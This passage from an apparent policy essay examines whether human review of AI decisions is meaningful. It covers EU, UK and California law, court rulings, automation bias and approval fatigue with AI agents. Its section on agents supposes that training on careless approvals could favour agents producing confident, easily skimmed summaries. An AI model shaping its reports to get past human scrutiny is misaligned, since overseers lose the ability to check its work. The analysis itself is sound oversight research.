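Through the 87 requests, staff gave a warning that was missing from the formal records. Reviewers know things that a log can't capture, such as whether they have the evidence they need, or whether they have ever accepted a recommendation they doubted because rejecting it meant writing an explanation. Neither the ICO's decision notice nor Privacy International's first analysis quotes an IPIC caseworker on these points.

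Reviewers' reports of how well they catch errors are much less reliable, because someone who misses an error usually doesn't know it. Their accounts of how they work can be wrong too. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning stated the correct rule in a questionnaire but had not followed it. A survey that asks whether reviewers always check the evidence will mostly measure whether they know they should.

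Some of what reviewers prefer also helps them catch errors. Quick access to the relevant passage saves effort and makes certain errors easier to find, so there is little reason to refuse it. Requests for more explanation deserve more caution, because people can find an explanation useful without becoming more accurate, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. A preference for fewer steps is harder to judge. Removing a form required only for rejections should help reviewers act on their doubts, but removing a required first judgement may mean they never consider the case without the AI's verdict.

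Interviews are more useful when they concern particular decisions. An interviewer could choose ten recommendations that an official accepted that morning, ask what the official looked at for each, and compare the answers with a log of the documents opened. Waiting longer would make the answers less reliable, since some airline pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The official must also be able to admit skipping a check without risking punishment, or the interview will produce the same answers as the questionnaire.

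If officials say that having to explain a rejection discourages them from rejecting IPIC's recommendations, the Home Office could test this by removing the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers. Experienced staff could then judge a sample of recommendations from both halves without seeing what the caseworkers decided. Their judgements would show how many of any additional rejections were mistakes.

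## What the law counts as meaningful human review

The Home Office defends IPIC by saying that its staff make the decisions. Under data protection law, that defence works only if the staff's involvement is real. People in the EU, the UK and California have extra rights over important decisions that a machine makes alone, but an organisation doesn't have to grant those rights if its human review meets the legal test. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems, and it regulates the design of the screen as well as the choice of reviewer.

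### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these affect their legal position or have a similarly serious impact on them. Profiling counts as automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

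The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection regulators, treat a decision as "solely" automated if staff routinely apply an automated result without any actual influence on it. Otherwise, any employee's click could count as involvement. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data.

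A review by a proctor who sees the word "copying" and a chart of keystrokes but can't open the recording would probably fail this test. But the guidelines don't require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and they don't forbid a form that reviewers must fill in only when they reject the AI's assessment.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea of token review in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków investigated every suspicion of fraud by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) adds that the court had no examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point (Fountain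 Court Chambers, 2023).

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. It told reporters that people are now involved in such decisions, according to *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026), but that does not establish whether their involvement is meaningful.

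### Scores that a lender relies on

Often one company produces the score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the figure to lenders. SCHUFA could argue that it makes no decisions, and a lender could argue that its staff make them. If both were right, Article 22 would not protect the applicant.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected that outcome in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) (the SCHUFA judgment, C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

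This looks past the lender's formal power to disagree, although staff who study every application will also follow an accurate score nearly every time.

The court didn't set a numerical threshold for "strongly", but a lender could measure its reliance on the score with the formula used earlier for AI graders. Suppose the decisions loan officers record before seeing the score match it 90% of the time, and their final decisions match it 99% of the time. The officers have deferred to the score in (0.99 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 90%, of disagreements. If they deferred in only 10%, final agreement would still be 91%, but the lender could argue much more convincingly that its officers decide for themselves.

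The judgment also matters to companies that sell AI assessments. A vendor of cheating scores can't assume that having a reviewer at the customer's end removes the vendor's obligations, because that depends partly on how the reviewer behaves.

### The UK's new test

The UK loosened its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

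Article 22A of the UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision is based on profiling. The parallel rules for law enforcement, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same definition.

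The UK's data protection regulator fills in the definition in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March 2026. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
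- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so spot-checking some decisions doesn't count as human review of the rest. A person must review each decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how that person was involved. A screen that lets a reviewer approve 50 flags with one click would be hard to defend unless the reviewer had examined each flag first.

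A reviewer can meet the last criterion by taking into account everything the system used, without seeing any independent evidence. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning. If the clock was faulty, the manager would be checking the flag against the same faulty data that produced it.

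The ICO asks for more when someone challenges a solely automated decision. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the reviewer should have the original facts and consider any new evidence from the person affected. It also advises organisations to monitor the results, because frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system. As with the Polish clerks' override rate, a low number of reversals does little to show that the system works.

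The ICO's earlier advice treated agreement with the AI more carefully. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Those reviewers' decisions might then count as solely automated. The second condition protects reviewers who often agree because the system is accurate, as long as they can show that they assessed its output.

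According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO indicated that a final version would follow that summer. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027.

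### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Under section 7001(e), quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and to have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

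California's rules on automated decisionmaking have final approval and do not cover decisions with qualifying human involvement, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027, as Wilson Elser's *California’s ADMT Regulations* explains.

The words "any other information" make this definition more demanding than the ICO's criteria in one respect. A business that holds other relevant evidence would take a risk by showing the reviewer only the AI's score and its inputs. But the definition doesn't require the reviewer to look at that evidence before the score, or to spend any particular time on it.

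### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to risk. Its high-risk list includes AI that marks students' work or detects cheating in exams at educational institutions. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

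- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

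These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Because Article 14 covers the interface, regulators could use it against a screen that makes errors needlessly hard to see. It is less clear whether they could use it against a screen that makes rejecting an assessment more work than accepting it. A reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject an assessment can still override it, even if the extra work makes that less likely.

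Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because the students in the 1999 flight experiment knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its bad instructions.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

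The value of a second person depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms a share p of false matches, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

share of false matches that both confirm = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two people must both confirm a match, and each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 9% of false matches. With a correlation of 0.5, both confirm 19.5%, and with perfect correlation, both confirm 30%, the same as one person alone. Their mistakes may well be correlated, because they look at the same pair of photographs with the same claim of a match above them. Requiring both to confirm also increases wrongful rejections. If each person independently rejects 10% of true matches, 19% are rejected when both must confirm.

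### The reviewer's authority, competence, information and records

The rules have a good deal in common, but differ most in what the reviewer must look at and what the organisation must keep.

| Rules | Authority | Competence | Other information | Proof of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with regulators' guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | In the Uber case, evidence that review was more than symbolic |
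| UK GDPR, with draft ICO guidance | To influence and change the outcome | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | A record of how the person was involved |
| California | To make or change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information | None specified in the definition |
| EU AI Act | To disregard, override or reverse the output | Competence, training and support | None specified in Article 14 | System logs, which must identify the people who verify biometric matches |

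None of these tests requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. Under their original guidelines, Duolingo's proctors had training, a recording to watch and the power to dismiss a flag, yet they upheld half of the planted flags.

The legal tests are better at detecting cursory reviews than mistakes made during a real review. Doctors who sign denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each can't be analysing other relevant information in most cases. A reviewer who reads the right document but misunderstands it leaves a record that looks much more like that of a proper review.

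Organisations often fail even the existing tests. The ICO studied more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

A reviewer who passes the legal test but misses errors can leave people worse off than if the decision had been fully automated. In the UK, the right to human intervention under Article 22C covers only solely automated decisions. In an invented example, an AI wrongly flags 100 honest candidates, and a qualified proctor catches 50 of the errors before the decisions take effect. The other 50 candidates have no right under Article 22C to another review. If the company had fully automated the decisions, all 100 would have been falsely accused at first, but 80 might have asked for a review, and a 70% success rate would have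 corrected 56 of the errors. An organisation can avoid this problem by offering appeals whether or not a person reviewed the original decision.

### Legitimacy and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they depended on people doing things that the evidence suggests they can't reliably do, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting its biases. He also argues that these policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that could not justify letting a system decide on its own can adopt it by giving an official the power to overrule it, even if the official seldom catches an error.

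Green's first point fits most of the experiments but not all the evidence. Screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, and law students in the Los Angeles court experiment caught most of an assistant's mistakes. These results show that oversight can work in some settings, but they don't justify a policy that assumes it will work everywhere.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, examines how blame was assigned after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, automation shaped what the operators could see and do, but much of the blame fell on them. A review screen can similarly shift blame onto one official by recording their name beside a decision that a vendor, a manager and a rushed schedule also shaped.

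Data protection law gives reviewers some protection because its duties fall mainly on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the staff in Kraków. But an employer can still discipline a reviewer for missing an error that the screen made hard to notice, and a log kept to prove that review took place would provide the evidence.

### Agents that ask for approval

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make these problems harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs weaken the abilities that oversight needs. Users have to pursue their own goals while following the agent's plan, checking its actions and approving its requests. Because the requests are frequent and the record of the agent's work is long, users begin approving requests without paying attention. They also do less of the underlying work themselves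 and may lose the skill to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on careless approvals, a risk already familiar from chatbots, will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. They point out that governance frameworks specify the abilities overseers must have but barely address whether people can realistically use them at each decision.

The evidence for the overall claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is weaker than the wording implies. It consists of early measurements of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, developers' accounts of their own work, and older research into automation. Writing an essay with AI is a different task from reviewing its output. A direct test would measure how many planted errors the same reviewers catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with people who did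 the work unaided.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and needs authorisation as it goes. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to handle agents.

Human review can fail because it comes too late, even when the reviewer is alert. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them and gives them no control. The ICO's draft guidance similarly requires human involvement while the decision can still change. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026 and expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk. A threshold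 that is too low would bring back the stream of requests that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

### Making institutions show that review works

Governments can accept these criticisms and still keep human review. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject that justification. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and to make sure staff can use their right to override it in practice.

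Planted errors could supply part of that evidence. A rule based on them would need to cover wrongful rejections too, and an independent body would have to check that the planted errors weren't too obvious. Mitchell and colleagues support using planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A regulator could limit this by asking for results by team rather than by individual reviewer.

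A more serious objection is that a school with three markers can't collect the hundreds of planted errors needed for a precise estimate. The AI Act's division of duties suggests that the provider could test the screen with a large group of reviewers, while each organisation runs a smaller check on its own cases. The local check would still matter because the provider's results might not apply to tired or less experienced staff.

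The UK could introduce such a requirement without a new Act, because Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, describing when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use this power to exclude review processes whose operators have never measured how many errors their reviewers catch, but they could also use it to declare a quick click sufficient.
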